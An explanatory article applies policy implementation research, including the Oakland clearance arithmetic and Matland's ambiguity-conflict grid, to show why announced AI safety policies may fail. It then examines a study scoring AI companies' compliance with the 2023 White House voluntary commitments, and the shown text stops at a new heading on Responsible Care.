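# Why announced AI safety policies and voluntary commitments may fail in implementation

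## What implementation research studies and the terms it uses

Implementation research is a branch of political science that studies what happens to a policy after a government adopts or announces it. It took shape in the United States in the early 1970s, when scholars examined President Johnson's Great Society programmes and found that they had delivered much less than the statutes promised. The same question arises about the many AI safety policies that governments and technology companies have since announced.

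The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues) is the largest count so far, covering 135 countries and jurisdictions. Researchers in each country looked for official AI frameworks (laws, policies, strategies) on 17 topics, including children's rights, safety and public procurement, and then for any government action to implement them. They found some form of commitment in 128 of the 135. Where a framework was active on a topic, they found evidence of implementation in only 55% of cases, and in developing economies only 45%.

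The 55% is probably generous to governments. The Index records a gap only where researchers found no corresponding government action at all, so a single workshop is enough to avoid one. Researchers found training courses or workshops in 70 countries, but an independent oversight body in 28 and a system for monitoring and evaluation in 22. The Index can also be too harsh, because its data stop at the end of September 2025 and a framework adopted that summer could count as unimplemented before anyone had had time to act on it. It does not cover the conduct of AI companies, which made many of the best-known safety promises.

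### Policy, output and outcome

In an invented example, a health ministry announces that hospitals must test every AI tool that reads X-rays before doctors rely on it. That announcement is the policy. Implementation is everything people then do to carry it out. An official drafts a test protocol, a hospital finds a technician, and the technician runs the tool on old scans. The test reports are outputs, which are what implementers produce. The outcome is the change in the world that the ministry wanted, which is fewer missed tumours. The implementation gap is the difference between what the policy said would happen and what people did.

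A policy can easily produce its outputs without improving outcomes, and outcomes can improve for other reasons. Every hospital might file its report but keep missing tumours because the test is poor, or hospitals might miss fewer tumours because the ministry also bought better scanners. Scholars disagree about whether implementation includes outcomes. *Learning from the Literature on Policy Implementation* (Najam, 1995) collects ten definitions of implementation, some of which include effects on people. *The Policy Implementation Process* (Van Meter and Van Horn, 1975) separates implementation from performance and impact. The narrower definition suits AI safety better because the outcome there is often that a disaster does not happen, which nobody can observe directly.

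Announced AI safety policies include several things that are not laws. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company that carries no legal penalty of its own if broken. A safety framework is a published document in which a company states which AI capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Theories based on statutes fit these policies imperfectly. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a paper on AI governance, observes that implementation research often follows one statute through the agencies that administer it, whereas AI rules are spread across instruments of different legal force. The company that makes a voluntary commitment is also responsible for carrying it out, and is often the main source of information about whether it did.

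### Four causes of failure

People who adopt a policy rarely carry it out themselves. The duty passes down a delegation chain, in the hospital case from the ministry to a regional authority, then to a hospital, then to a radiology department that depends on the tool's vendor. Economists call whoever hands over a task the principal and whoever takes it on the agent. The agent usually knows more than the principal about how well it did the work, and has its own interests. The ministry receives a completed checklist. The hospital can watch the test but cannot inspect the data on which the vendor trained the tool. The vendor knows about the data but wants to make a sale. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) lists this imbalance of knowledge between regulators and developers among common obstacles to governing digital technology. Herbert Kaufman, whom Najam quotes, gave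 three possible explanations for trouble inside any hierarchy: subordinates do not know what their superiors want, cannot do it, or refuse to.

Long chains also require more clearances. A clearance is an agreement that a separate actor must give before a programme can continue, and an actor can hold up a programme this way without opposing it. Pressman and Wildavsky's study of a stalled jobs programme in Oakland made the point famous. *Top-down and Bottom-up Approaches to Implementation Research* (Sabatier, 1986) compares two tasks carried out by the same agencies, California's coastal commissions. The commissions had all the legal authority they needed to protect scenic views, and they did it well. They had less success giving the public access to the beach, which took the cooperation of at least half a dozen other agencies. When a long chain is the cause, work typically stops at a handover,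 with a draft waiting for somebody's approval. Another sign is a body at the top that has only reports from below and has never checked one.

Capacity is the staff, expertise, money, legal powers and access that a body needs to do its task. A body that lacks capacity may still agree entirely with the policy. *Implementation Failures as Learning Pathologies* (Dunlop, 2020) describes a Scottish scheme to notify family doctors when police had assessed a woman as at high risk of domestic abuse. The recording system was too complex and the protocol too hard to read, and the scheme failed. The sign of missing capacity is that a body tries to do its duty but finishes only the easy parts, misses deadlines on the technical ones and has posts it cannot fill. For AI, access is the easiest of these needs to overlook, and a testing body with money and experts can do little if a company will not hand over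 the model.

Two forewords to the Global Index disagree about how much a lack of capacity explains weak AI governance in developing countries. Robert Opp of the United Nations Development Programme attributes these countries' low implementation scores to limited financing, infrastructure and technical skill, along with weak bargaining power. Vilas Dhar of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation rejects capacity as the explanation for their shortage of binding AI rules, and points to Peru, which has written a broad binding law. Dhar thinks these governments lack bargaining power instead, because they must regulate technology that they depend on and cannot replace.

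An unfunded mandate is a duty imposed without the money or staff to perform it. The implementer lacks capacity because whoever adopted the policy chose to take the credit and leave the expense to someone else. The implementer then ranks the new duty below those its budget covers, and does the least that might count as compliance. It is easy to check whether a duty with a deadline in the legal text has a matching line in any budget. But a missing budget line is weaker evidence that implementation will fail than it seems. *A qualitative exploration of pharmacovigilance policy implementation in Jordan, Oman, and Kuwait* (Garashi, Steinke and Schafheutle, 2021) compared three countries that had adopted the same regional guideline on monitoring the side effects of medicines. None had a dedicated budget for it, and each national centre had five full-time staff. Jordan and Oman still had working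 systems, while Kuwait's centre was not yet official.

The remaining cause is that nobody may have expected the policy to change much. A symbolic policy is one whose main effect is to show concern or confirm a value, whatever happens in practice. In the classic account, *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), the political scientist Murray Edelman argued that a regulatory law can reassure a worried but unorganised public, whose attention then drifts away, while the organised interests it was supposed to restrain still get what they want. This can happen without a conspiracy if the public can see the announcement but cannot easily see the enforcement.

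Vague wording alone is weak evidence that a policy is symbolic. Weaver (2012) finds that governments may announce policies with key elements undecided for ordinary reasons, such as keeping an election promise, leaving room to learn from experience, or getting a proposal through the Cabinet. Dunlop adds a less innocent reason, that ambiguity satisfies audiences who want different things and helps policymakers avoid blame later. Better signs of a symbolic policy are that nobody is responsible for enforcing it and that its sponsors don't react when nothing happens.

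### When the structure exists and the work goes on as before

Organisations have their own version of symbolic policy. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that many formal structures exist because society expects a proper organisation to have them. Adopting such a structure brings legitimacy and resources, but following it every day might get in the way of the work. The organisation therefore keeps the structure without letting it govern daily decisions, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers need not be cynical about this, and those inside may sincerely believe that the structure works, particularly where nobody measures results.

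Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, looked for decoupling in the technology industry by interviewing 26 people in the United States who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at companies. The interviewees had often succeeded in creating routines, such as documentation and steps in the product release process. They had much less success in changing the products, because they had no authority over them. Product teams tended to listen only when an ethics concern was also a legal risk or a quality defect. Twenty-six interviews cannot show how common this is, and the researchers did not examine the products. Similarly, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 empirical studies and found that responsible-AI work had become more professional and routine, while the people doing it still often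 lacked training and organisational support.

*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (Frimpong, 2026) suggests some signs of decoupling that would be visible from outside: an advisory committee without a veto, principles without enforcement, and governance jobs that are separate from operational decisions. The paper is conceptual and presents no data, but the signs can at least be checked. The most telling evidence would be a case in which a governance body said no and the company went ahead anyway.

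The sociologist Lauren Edelman showed how such structures can come to shape the law they were meant to satisfy. From the early 1990s on, Edelman studied American civil rights statutes, which forbade discrimination at work without specifying what employers had to do. Employers responded with written policies, special offices and grievance procedures, which personnel professionals spread from firm to firm. Over time judges came to accept these structures as evidence of compliance, sometimes without asking whether they worked, so the regulated organisations had in effect defined what the law required. The sign of this process is a regulator or court that checks whether a firm has a procedure but not whether it works. AI safety frameworks are open to the same process, since companies write them and courts or regulators could easily use them to interpret a vague legal duty to manage risk.

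### Matland's grid

The Jordanian and Omani cases suggest that a lack of money badly harms some policies and barely affects others. Richard Matland (1995) proposed that two properties of a policy, ambiguity and conflict, determine which factor decides the outcome of its implementation. A policy is ambiguous when its goals or the means of reaching them are uncertain. Conflict exists when more than one organisation sees the policy as directly relevant to its interests and their views are incompatible. Combining low or high ambiguity with low or high conflict gives four types of implementation. The example in each cell comes from a later review, *Understanding the implementation of evidence-informed policies and practices from a policy perspective*.

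| | Low conflict | High conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **Low ambiguity** | Administrative: resources decide the result (eradicating smallpox) | Political: power decides the result (public transit) |
| **High ambiguity** | Experimental: the people who happen to take part decide the result (Head Start, preschool programmes for poor children) | Symbolic: the strength of local coalitions decides the result (youth employment agencies) |

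The ministry's rule on X-ray tools could fall into any of the cells. If it prescribes a test on 500 old scans with a pass mark, and nobody objects, implementation is administrative and fails only for lack of technicians, money or information. If vendors fight the pass mark, implementation becomes political. Compliance then depends on who can compel or buy off whom, although the clear wording makes it easy to see who has not complied. If the ministry merely asks hospitals to "assure" their tools, and everyone approves, each hospital will invent its own procedure. Results will vary, and some hospitals will neglect the matter. If the wording is vague and people also disagree about what it should mean, they will fight over it within each hospital, and the stronger local side will win.

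A vague and contested policy can produce real change wherever its supporters are strong, so Matland's "symbolic implementation" is not the same as a symbolic policy.

Garashi and colleagues used the grid in their study of medicines monitoring, for which they interviewed 56 officials and company staff. They placed Jordan and Oman in the administrative cell. In Kuwait they saw high ambiguity and a mixture of experimental and symbolic implementation. All the staff of Kuwait's national centre thought the policy was clear, but many of the company employees who had to follow it did not. People at different ends of a delegation chain can disagree about whether a policy is clear, so a rule's author is a poor judge of its clarity.

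Matland stressed that both properties are matters of degree, with no sharp boundaries between the types. In a later chapter, Sabatier wrote that theoretical work on implementation had essentially stopped in the late 1980s, and he counted Matland's article among the failed attempts to revive it. The grid helps an observer decide what to look at, but its ability to predict outcomes is doubtful.

### From the top and from the bottom

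Matland was trying to settle a quarrel between two schools. Top-down researchers begin with a decision by a central authority and ask how far officials and target groups acted on it, and why. The best-known statement is by Paul Sabatier and Daniel Mazmanian. They named five conditions for success in *The Conditions of Effective Implementation* (1979) and later worked with six:

- clear and consistent objectives;
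- an adequate causal theory, meaning a sound idea of how the required actions would produce the desired change, with enough authority to bring those actions about;
- a legal structure that encourages compliance, with few clearances, suitable sanctions and a sympathetic agency in charge;
- committed and skilful officials;
- continuing support from interest groups, legislators and the executive;
- no social or economic change that undermines the political support or the causal theory.

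A legislature can settle the objectives, the causal theory and the legal structure when it writes the statute. The other conditions depend on later politics and events. After about two dozen applications, Sabatier reviewed the list and conceded that requiring clear and consistent objectives had been a mistake, because very few programmes meet that standard. Support from the implementing agency had mattered most consistently. He also reported evidence from European higher education that moderately ambitious reforms do best, because very small ones attract too little commitment to be carried through and sweeping ones provoke too much resistance. Sabatier acknowledged that he was assessing his own work, though he and Mazmanian had chosen only seven of the twenty-four cases.

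Bottom-up researchers start with the people who deal with a problem locally and ask about their goals, contacts and daily activities. Benny Hjern and colleagues studied job training in Sweden this way and concluded that success depended far more on the skills of particular local individuals than on the efforts of central government. The approach can also show that other factors mattered more than the policy meant to address the problem. Kenneth Hanf found that energy policy and fuel prices shaped pollution control in Dutch firms more than the government's pollution programmes did. A researcher who began with those programmes would probably have missed this. Two ideas from this school, street-level bureaucracy and backward mapping, also start from the person who finally applies the rule.

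Top-down and bottom-up researchers each make a fair criticism of the other's approach. Top-down studies tend to treat everyone except the lawmakers as an obstacle, and they struggle where many rules and bodies overlap and none is in charge, as in much of AI governance. Bottom-up studies take local actors' attitudes as given. Sabatier remarks that they would have noticed that California's coastal officials cared about the environment, but not that the drafters of the law had arranged the appointments to make that likely. Judging whether someone kept a promise has to start with its text, as the top-down school does, because a gap can only be measured against a stated policy. Finding out why the promise failed usually requires studying the people who were supposed to carry it out, as the bottom-up school does.

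### A field that studies failures

Dunlop writes that "in many ways, the study of implementation is the study of policy failure." This focus on failure is a serious weakness. Most of the early American studies examined a single programme, often one already in trouble, and listed the obstacles it had met. A researcher who looks only at stalled programmes will find many clearances in each, but successful programmes may have had just as many. Without cases of both kinds, researchers cannot tell a cause of failure from a normal feature of government, and their theory will predict more failure than occurs.

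Malcolm Goggin describes how failure came to seem less inevitable as more studies appeared, and how researchers began to ask why some programmes went better than others. Sabatier points out that most studies covered four to six years. When researchers followed programmes for about a decade, some apparent failures looked better. One was American federal aid for disadvantaged schoolchildren, whose supporters had used early bad evaluations to strengthen the law. Few AI safety policies were even five years old by the end of 2026, so judging one a failure may be premature, although slow success is less useful when the technology changes every few months.

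### Five results

Part of the remedy is to distinguish failures from other disappointing results. An announced policy can have five results, and the hospital rule illustrates them all.

- It is done when hospitals test their tools and keep the ones that fail away from patients. Whether fewer tumours go unnoticed is a further question, about the outcome.
- It is done on paper when the reports exist and hospitals use the tools whatever the reports say. This is decoupling, and more reports will not cure it. Somebody needs the authority to stop a tool.
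- It is weakened or postponed when the ministry exempts small hospitals or moves the deadline by two years. A formal decision changes the duty, which distinguishes this from a deadline that hospitals simply miss.
- It is never done when no protocol appears or no hospital runs a test. Long chains, missing capacity and missing money are the first places to look.
- It is revoked when a new minister withdraws the rule. The hospitals may have been carrying it out perfectly well, and extra staff or clearer wording would not have saved it.

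Revocation and weakening are both reversals, in which someone with the power to change the policy did so, for reasons that are more political than administrative. The boundaries between outcomes are not always sharp. A minister who wants to get rid of a rule can withhold its funding without ever formally revoking it, and a promise with several parts can have several results at once. Results also change over time, so an assessment needs a date. A rule that nobody carried out in its first year may be in full operation by its third, or may no longer exist.

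## Oakland, 1966: how a funded programme stalled between many approvals

Unemployment was a serious problem in Oakland, California, throughout the 1960s, particularly among young black men. In 1966 the US Economic Development Administration (EDA), then about a year old, began a programme to create permanent jobs for minority workers there by paying for public works. *Implementation* (Pressman and Wildavsky, 1984), first published in 1973, describes what followed.

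The central project was a hangar and terminal. According to *The EDA in Oakland* (O'Toole, 2011), the plan was for the EDA to pay for the construction and for a private company to lease the terminal, expand its business and hire minority workers. The money was available, local actors seemed to be in favour, and there was little visible conflict. Yet after several years, almost none of the plan had been carried out. Pressman and Wildavsky attributed this to "prosaic and everyday" causes rather than to any villain: many participants had to give their approval, and agreements had to last after people had reached them.

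### Who had to agree

Miernyk (1977), in *EDA and the Objectives of Regional Development Policy*, explains how the approvals multiplied. The EDA wanted its projects to stimulate wider economic growth, to be administratively and financially sound, and to employ a significant number of Oakland's jobless black residents. Few of those residents had the skills the planned projects required, so the programme also needed training courses, which brought in the Department of Labor. Each aim was reasonable, but each gave somebody else a reason to examine the project. The port, the city and the company also had their own decisions to make.

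Miernyk also reports that Pressman and Wildavsky blamed the number of conflicting interest groups, which seems at odds with O'Toole's remark that conflict appeared minimal. The most likely explanation is that people agreed on the goal but disagreed about the terms. Someone can want jobs for Oakland and still argue about who pays for a cost overrun.

The EDA tried to speed up the Oakland projects by giving them to a special task force made up mostly of young staff members. The agency's Washington staff apparently did not share their sense of urgency, and Miernyk found no evidence that the task force speeded anything up. According to Davis (1968), an oral history interview with the EDA's head, the agency also had two presidential appointees at the top until one of them, Eugene Foley, left. Ross Davis then combined the two jobs in October 1966, the year the Oakland programme began. A new head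 inherits the agreements but may have other priorities, and people who consented to please the old head may want to discuss the agreements again.

### What the money bought

By the end of 1972 the EDA had spent more than $26 million on 53 projects in Oakland. Nearly a third of the agency's public works money for California went to the city. The projects had long delays and cost overruns, although Miernyk notes that countless other public works have too. Pressman and Wildavsky judged the programme a failure, apart from one relatively small project, the West Oakland Health Center.

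Oakland's mayor, John Reading, disagreed. After the *New York Times* reviewed the book favourably, he wrote to the newspaper that the port had counted more than 5,000 new jobs from a marine terminal and an industrial park, about 40% of them held by minority workers. That would be about 2,000 jobs for the people the programme was meant to help.

This claim was hard to check. Miernyk found regular employment figures only for a five-county labour market area, where unemployment rose from 5.0% in 1965 to 5.7% in 1972. In so large an area, a few thousand jobs on the Oakland waterfront could easily go unnoticed. The city's own figures are not much more help, because unemployment rose among men and fell among women between 1966 and 1970. The share of employed Oakland residents who worked in the city also fell, from 69% in 1960 to about 51% in 1970.

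Whether the programme failed therefore depends on when one looks and what one measures. After a few years, it had delivered little of what it had promised. By the end of 1972 it had produced many of its outputs, late and over budget, and the dispute had moved to the outcome. If the book had appeared five years later, it might have described a less striking case of slow construction. The delay still harmed anyone who needed work in 1967.

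A more direct way to create jobs might have helped. The plan required builders to finish, a company to expand, and that company to hire people who first had to be trained. Miernyk classified the EDA's public works spending nationwide and found that only 7% went to projects tied to a particular business that would not otherwise have come or grown. Almost 79% went to general amenities such as water and sewer systems. Oakland's projects were more closely linked to jobs, but the jobs still depended on a private company's later decisions, which would have been uncertain even with instant approvals.

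### The arithmetic of 70 clearances

Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 clearances, or separate agreements, that the Oakland programme needed, and calculated the chance of getting them all. Suppose that each agreement is given with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that one refusal stops the programme. The chance of getting all 70 is then *p* to the power 70.

| Chance of each agreement | Chance of obtaining all 70 | Success becomes less likely than not at |
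|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.0000002 | the 4th clearance |
| 0.90 | 0.0006 | the 7th |
| 0.95 | 0.028 | the 14th |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | the 69th |

Even if every participant were 95% likely to agree at each of the 70 clearances, the programme would have less than a 3% chance of passing them all. Its chances would fall below one half at the 14th clearance. For a 90% chance overall, the probability of agreement at each clearance would have to be about 99.85%.

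Raising *p* from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies the chance of success by about 18, but few observers could tell in advance which figure fit the officials involved. The number of clearances also depends partly on the analyst, who might count a committee's approval once or count each member's separately. Splitting the same process into more clearances without raising *p* to match makes success look less likely.

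### Why delay grows even when nobody refuses

Refusal was not the main problem in Oakland. Suppose all 70 actors are certain to agree, but each takes two weeks and waits for the one before. The programme then needs 140 weeks, or about two years and eight months, even though nobody has been obstructive or slow.

In practice, approvals take longer for ordinary reasons. An official may support the programme but have several others to deal with first, or lack the power to sign. Two parties may wait for each other, as when a company wants to know the rent before it approves a design, and the landlord wants to see the design before setting the rent. Delay also creates the need for new approvals. Construction costs rise past the budget during the wait, and somebody has to approve more money. Meanwhile, the people who made the original agreements move to other jobs.

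Seeking all the approvals at once helps less than one might expect, because the programme must still wait for the slowest. If 70 actors each have an independent 5% chance of taking a full year, there is a 97% chance that at least one will.

### Bowen's reply

Plenty of large federal programmes succeed, though the calculation implies that almost none would. Elinor Bowen addressed this paradox in 1982, accepting that probability theory was relevant but arguing that Pressman and Wildavsky had used too little of it. Clearances are not independent, people who are refused can ask again, and a negotiator can bargain over several issues together.

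Persistence makes the largest difference. In the worst row of the table, each actor agrees with probability 0.8. If each clearance can be attempted up to three times, the chance of obtaining it rises to 0.992, because all three attempts fail with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. The chance of obtaining all 70 clearances then rises from 0.0000002 to about 0.57. With up to two attempts it would be only 0.06, and with up to four it would be 0.89.

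Packaging reduces the number of separate decisions. If a negotiator can combine the 70 clearances into ten packages, each with a 0.95 chance of acceptance, the overall chance is 0.60 instead of 0.028. This works when an actor who dislikes one item will accept it in return for another. In a bandwagon, agreement by some actors makes others more likely to agree. If the first five each agree with probability 0.95, and their support raises the probability for each of the other 65 to 0.999, the overall chance is about 0.73. Bowen's remaining tactic was to drop the parts of the policy that need the most approvals, which can save a programme but also weakens it.

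The figure of 0.57 holds only if an actor who has just refused is as likely as ever to agree next time. That is a fair assumption when the refusal was an accident of timing, but a firm opponent will refuse the tenth request as readily as the first. If one actor in a hundred will never agree, and the programme needs all 70, persistence cannot raise its chance of success above about 0.49. Bowen's optimism is therefore better suited to a case like Oakland, where most participants were friendly and distracted, than to one where a few participants stand to lose a great deal.

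In *Improbable Implementation*, Alexander (1989) retested the original model and criticised it more harshly than Bowen had. He concluded that its apparent proof depended on its assumptions and computations, that the probabilities had no empirical basis, and that the model fitted only one special case of implementation. He also suggested that successful implementation may require organisations to depend on one another, which is hard to reconcile with treating every connection as one more chance to fail. O'Toole makes a related complaint about the book as a whole, that its theory was fitted to a gripping story after the fact. He also doubts the book's claim to be first, since it ignored decades of relevant work in public administration.

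Alexander's criticism seems right, so nobody should quote 0.0000002 as an estimate. The criticism still allows a more modest claim, that additional required approvals take time and give more people a chance to stop or alter a programme, though even this has exceptions. The better evidence for this claim comes from comparisons such as Sabatier's of the two tasks of California's coastal commissions. Hupe (2011), in *The thesis of incongruent implementation*, revisits the idea that more links lead to less faithful results and asks what is known about the variables between a government's intentions and its performance.

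### What changes when there is a deadline

Bowen's reply depends heavily on having time to try again, and many AI policies don't have much. In the example where each request takes two weeks and succeeds with probability 0.8, sponsors who keep asking until everyone agrees will need 87 or 88 requests on average, which take about 175 weeks if made one after another. Persistence turns a nearly hopeless programme into one that succeeds after three years and four months. If the sponsors have only two years before an election, the programme still fails, because they could expect to obtain only about 40 clearances in that time.

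An election also breaks the assumption that approvals are independent, in a way that Bowen's bandwagon does not cover. A new government may replace the heads of several agencies within weeks, which may call all their agreements into question at once. A policy whose approvals all depend on one political sponsor can move quickly, but it can lose them all if that sponsor leaves office.

Approvals can also go out of date when technology changes. A marine terminal designed in 1966 was still useful when it opened years later, but a safety test that a dozen bodies have agreed on for one generation of AI models may miss what the next generation can do. Revising the test may mean going back to some of the same bodies. If approvals expire faster than the sponsors can collect them, the programme never finishes, even if everyone supports it. Agreeing once on a procedure for updating the test, and leaving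 the details to one body, would avoid many of the repeat approvals but give that body considerable power.

A deadline can also help, depending on what happens when it passes. If a rule takes effect on a fixed date even if some guidelines aren't ready, a slow participant cannot block it, although companies may have to comply with a duty that nobody has explained. If the rule waits for the last approval, anyone who dislikes it can defeat it by delaying, without opposing it in public. This matters especially for the EU's AI Act, which relies on standards bodies and 27 member states.

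The Oakland model is much less useful for explaining why a company's voluntary commitment fails. A company that promises to test its own AI models before release needs few outside approvals, and its chief executive can usually settle disputes between departments. If the tests do not happen, the company's own incentives are probably a better explanation than missing approvals.

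## The 2023 White House commitments and earlier industry pledges

In July 2023 seven American AI companies made eight promises to the White House about how they would develop their most powerful models. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) is the original text. In short, the companies promised to:

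1. have people inside and outside the company try to make their models do harm, which the industry calls red-teaming;
2. share information about risks with each other and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) against theft and disloyal staff;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, with watermarks or records of origin;
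6. publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, including the results of safety tests;
7. prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The promises about particular models covered only those "more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the models that a new one had to surpass. A company that released a good but not leading model could argue that these promises did not apply. For the September signatories, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) instead covered models more powerful than the company's own best one. This brought in companies that were unlikely ever to lead the industry. But the new text also committed companies to looking for the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use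 case", which left them to decide what was relevant.

Nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their commitments, and there was no penalty for breaking them. The third-party oversight that some of the commitments called for, according to PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), applied to the models, which outside experts were supposed to test, and not to the companies' compliance. The closest thing to monitoring was the sixth commitment, under which the companies would publish reports about themselves. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered the same issues, and the White House called them "only a first step" towards binding rules. When the second group signed, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence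 Companies* (2023) repeated that the administration was moving urgently on regulation.

### Scoring the promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) was the first comprehensive attempt to find out what the companies had done. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 smaller ones, called indicators. For each indicator, a company received one point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it was doing what it had promised, and zero otherwise. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they judged the company's flagship model.

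Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. The researchers call the 76% substantial agreement, but two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the commitments.

The average score was 52% in the published abstract and 53.3% in the paper's detailed results. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four points (13%), but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Average scores vary even more between commitments, as do scores on the indicators within each commitment.

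| Commitment | Average score | Indicator that most companies met | Indicator that fewest companies met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 35% | Testing by outsiders (8 of 16) | Testing for every listed risk (2) |
| Information sharing | 53% | Joining a forum (16) | Giving government non-public information (2) |
| Security of model weights | 17% | Secure storage (4) | Programme to detect insider threats (1) |
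| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Adding AI to an existing scheme (7) | Setting up a new scheme (4) |
| Watermarking | 92% | Marking images (15) | Marking audio (14) |
| Public reporting | 64% | Reporting capabilities (16) | Reporting tests for severe risks (5) |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Safety research (12) | Empowering trust and safety teams (2) |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | Supporting research on them (9) | Helping citizens understand AI (0) |

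The 17% score for weight security, with 11 companies at zero, comes from the paper's abstract. The detailed tables show 23% because Palantir received all three points there on the ground that it does not build frontier models. The watermarking score is high for a similar reason, since the eight companies whose models produce no sound or images received full marks by default. Leaving out the points for promises that did not apply lowers the overall average to just under 50%.

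The companies had promised to "establish or join a forum" for sharing information, and they could keep that promise by joining one and doing little else. All 16 belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, so all received the point for joining a forum. Only seven belonged to a forum that, in the researchers' judgement, circulated sensitive information about risks, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the institute access to their models for testing.

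The rubric is sometimes stricter than the commitments. In the fourth commitment, companies promised to set up rewards for people who find flaws in their AI systems *or* to add those systems to an existing reward scheme. Wang and colleagues made these two separate indicators, so Google, which had extended its existing scheme, scored 50% for a promise it had kept in full. Eight of the 16 companies had done one or the other, but the average score was only 34%. The researchers also judged the September signatories on whether they had tested for every risk on the July list, although those companies had promised to do so only where relevant.

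### A vague promise and a precise one

"Protecting children" is one of the vaguest phrases in the commitments. It could mean keeping young children away from chatbots, preventing models from generating sexual images of minors, or almost anything else that benefits children. The researchers had to choose an interpretation. They looked mainly for work against child sexual abuse material, such as partnerships with charities in that field, and eleven companies passed.

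Some companies received the point without doing anything new. Salesforce received it for its part in a task force on child abuse material, but the researchers' source dates from 2019, four years before Salesforce signed. Meta received it for working with two child protection organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. The researchers' rule was to credit any constructive step, even if the company did something else that undermined it.

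The promise to limit access to model weights "to those whose job function requires it" is specific enough that a reader can picture a violation, such as a marketing employee being able to copy the file, so the researchers could reject near misses. Cohere received no point for its published statement that only authorised employees who needed access to its cloud infrastructure had it, because infrastructure is not the same as weights. Anthropic also received no point, because its safety framework covered tools for managing access but did not specify that they restricted access to the weights. OpenAI received the point for describing an internal service that controls who can reach sensitive resources, including weights. Google and Microsoft were the only other companies to receive it on evidence.

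Vague promises did not always get higher scores than precise ones. The researchers decided that "empowering" a trust and safety team meant giving it resources and authority, and only Google and Inflection passed. No company passed on helping citizens to understand AI. Microsoft and OpenAI had started a $2 million fund for AI education, but the researchers gave OpenAI no point for it because the fund's description covered what AI can do and not its nature, limitations or impact. The number of companies that passed on a vague promise ranged from zero to 11, depending largely on the standard the researchers chose, and companies choose that standard themselves when no outsider is scoring them.

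The gap between 11 passes and three cannot be due to wording alone, because companies like to publicise their work for children and have good reasons to keep quiet about security.

### What a zero means

The study's most important limitation is that it scores disclosure. A company that guards its weights carefully but has published nothing about it gets the same zero as one that leaves them unprotected. The companies had promised to publish information only in the sixth commitment and one clause of the first. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and also acknowledge that describing security measures in detail can weaken them.

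They reply that the commitments were public and prominent, and that the companies had spoken in favour of transparency, so it is fair to judge them on what they disclose. Companies can also raise their scores by publishing more. Since each indicator for weight security was met by at least one company, it must be possible to publish some security information without helping anyone steal the weights.

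This is a good argument that the companies should have told the public more, but missing evidence does not show that they broke their promises. Outsiders had no basis for trusting the weight security of the 11 companies that scored zero on it, though some of those companies may have had excellent security.

Public reporting is different because the companies promised to publish, so a gap here is much more likely to be real. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only five reported tests for severe risks such as help with weapons, and only five reported the results of attempts to make the model misbehave. A company could still answer that its flagship model was not powerful enough for the promise to apply. For instance, the researchers judged Microsoft on Phi-4, which Microsoft called a small language model, but Microsoft's promise covered only models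 beyond the industry frontier.

The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything, because the researchers did not measure what the companies were doing before July 2023 or score any company that had not signed. OpenAI might have earned its score of 83% without signing the commitments.

### Watermarks can be checked from outside

The promise to mark AI-generated content is one of the easiest to check. Anyone can ask a public image generator for a picture and look for the mark. If a tester generates 1,000 varied images and finds the mark in every one, probably fewer than about 0.3% of the system's images lack it. The tester can then crop, compress or screenshot the images and count how many marks survive. The companies also promised tools for detecting their own content, and a tester can run those on ordinary photographs to see how often they raise a false alarm. Outsiders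 can do all of this without the company's permission, but they cannot test the security of its model weights without trying to break in.

Among the eight companies that made audio or image models, the average score was 84%, higher than for any other commitment. Amazon stated that every image and video from its Nova models carried a watermark, and Google had built SynthID, which applies and detects watermarks. Six of the eight sat on the steering committee of an industry coalition that writes a standard for recording where content comes from. That probably helped, since they did not each have to invent a standard. Apple scored zero. It had said it intended to label AI-generated images, but the researchers found no evidence that it had done so.

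These scores also rest on what the companies published. Wang and colleagues did not generate images and check them for marks, so the 84% reflects companies' statements that they had working systems. Measuring how well those systems work would require a separate test.

Even the watermarking commitment has a loophole. The companies promised to mark content from systems "introduced after the watermarking system is developed" but had no deadline for developing one, so a company that never finished its watermark would not break its promise. Marking is easier to measure than the intended result, which was for people to know when a picture is artificial. That result also depends on whether websites keep the marks and display them, and on whether anybody looks.

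### Responsible Care

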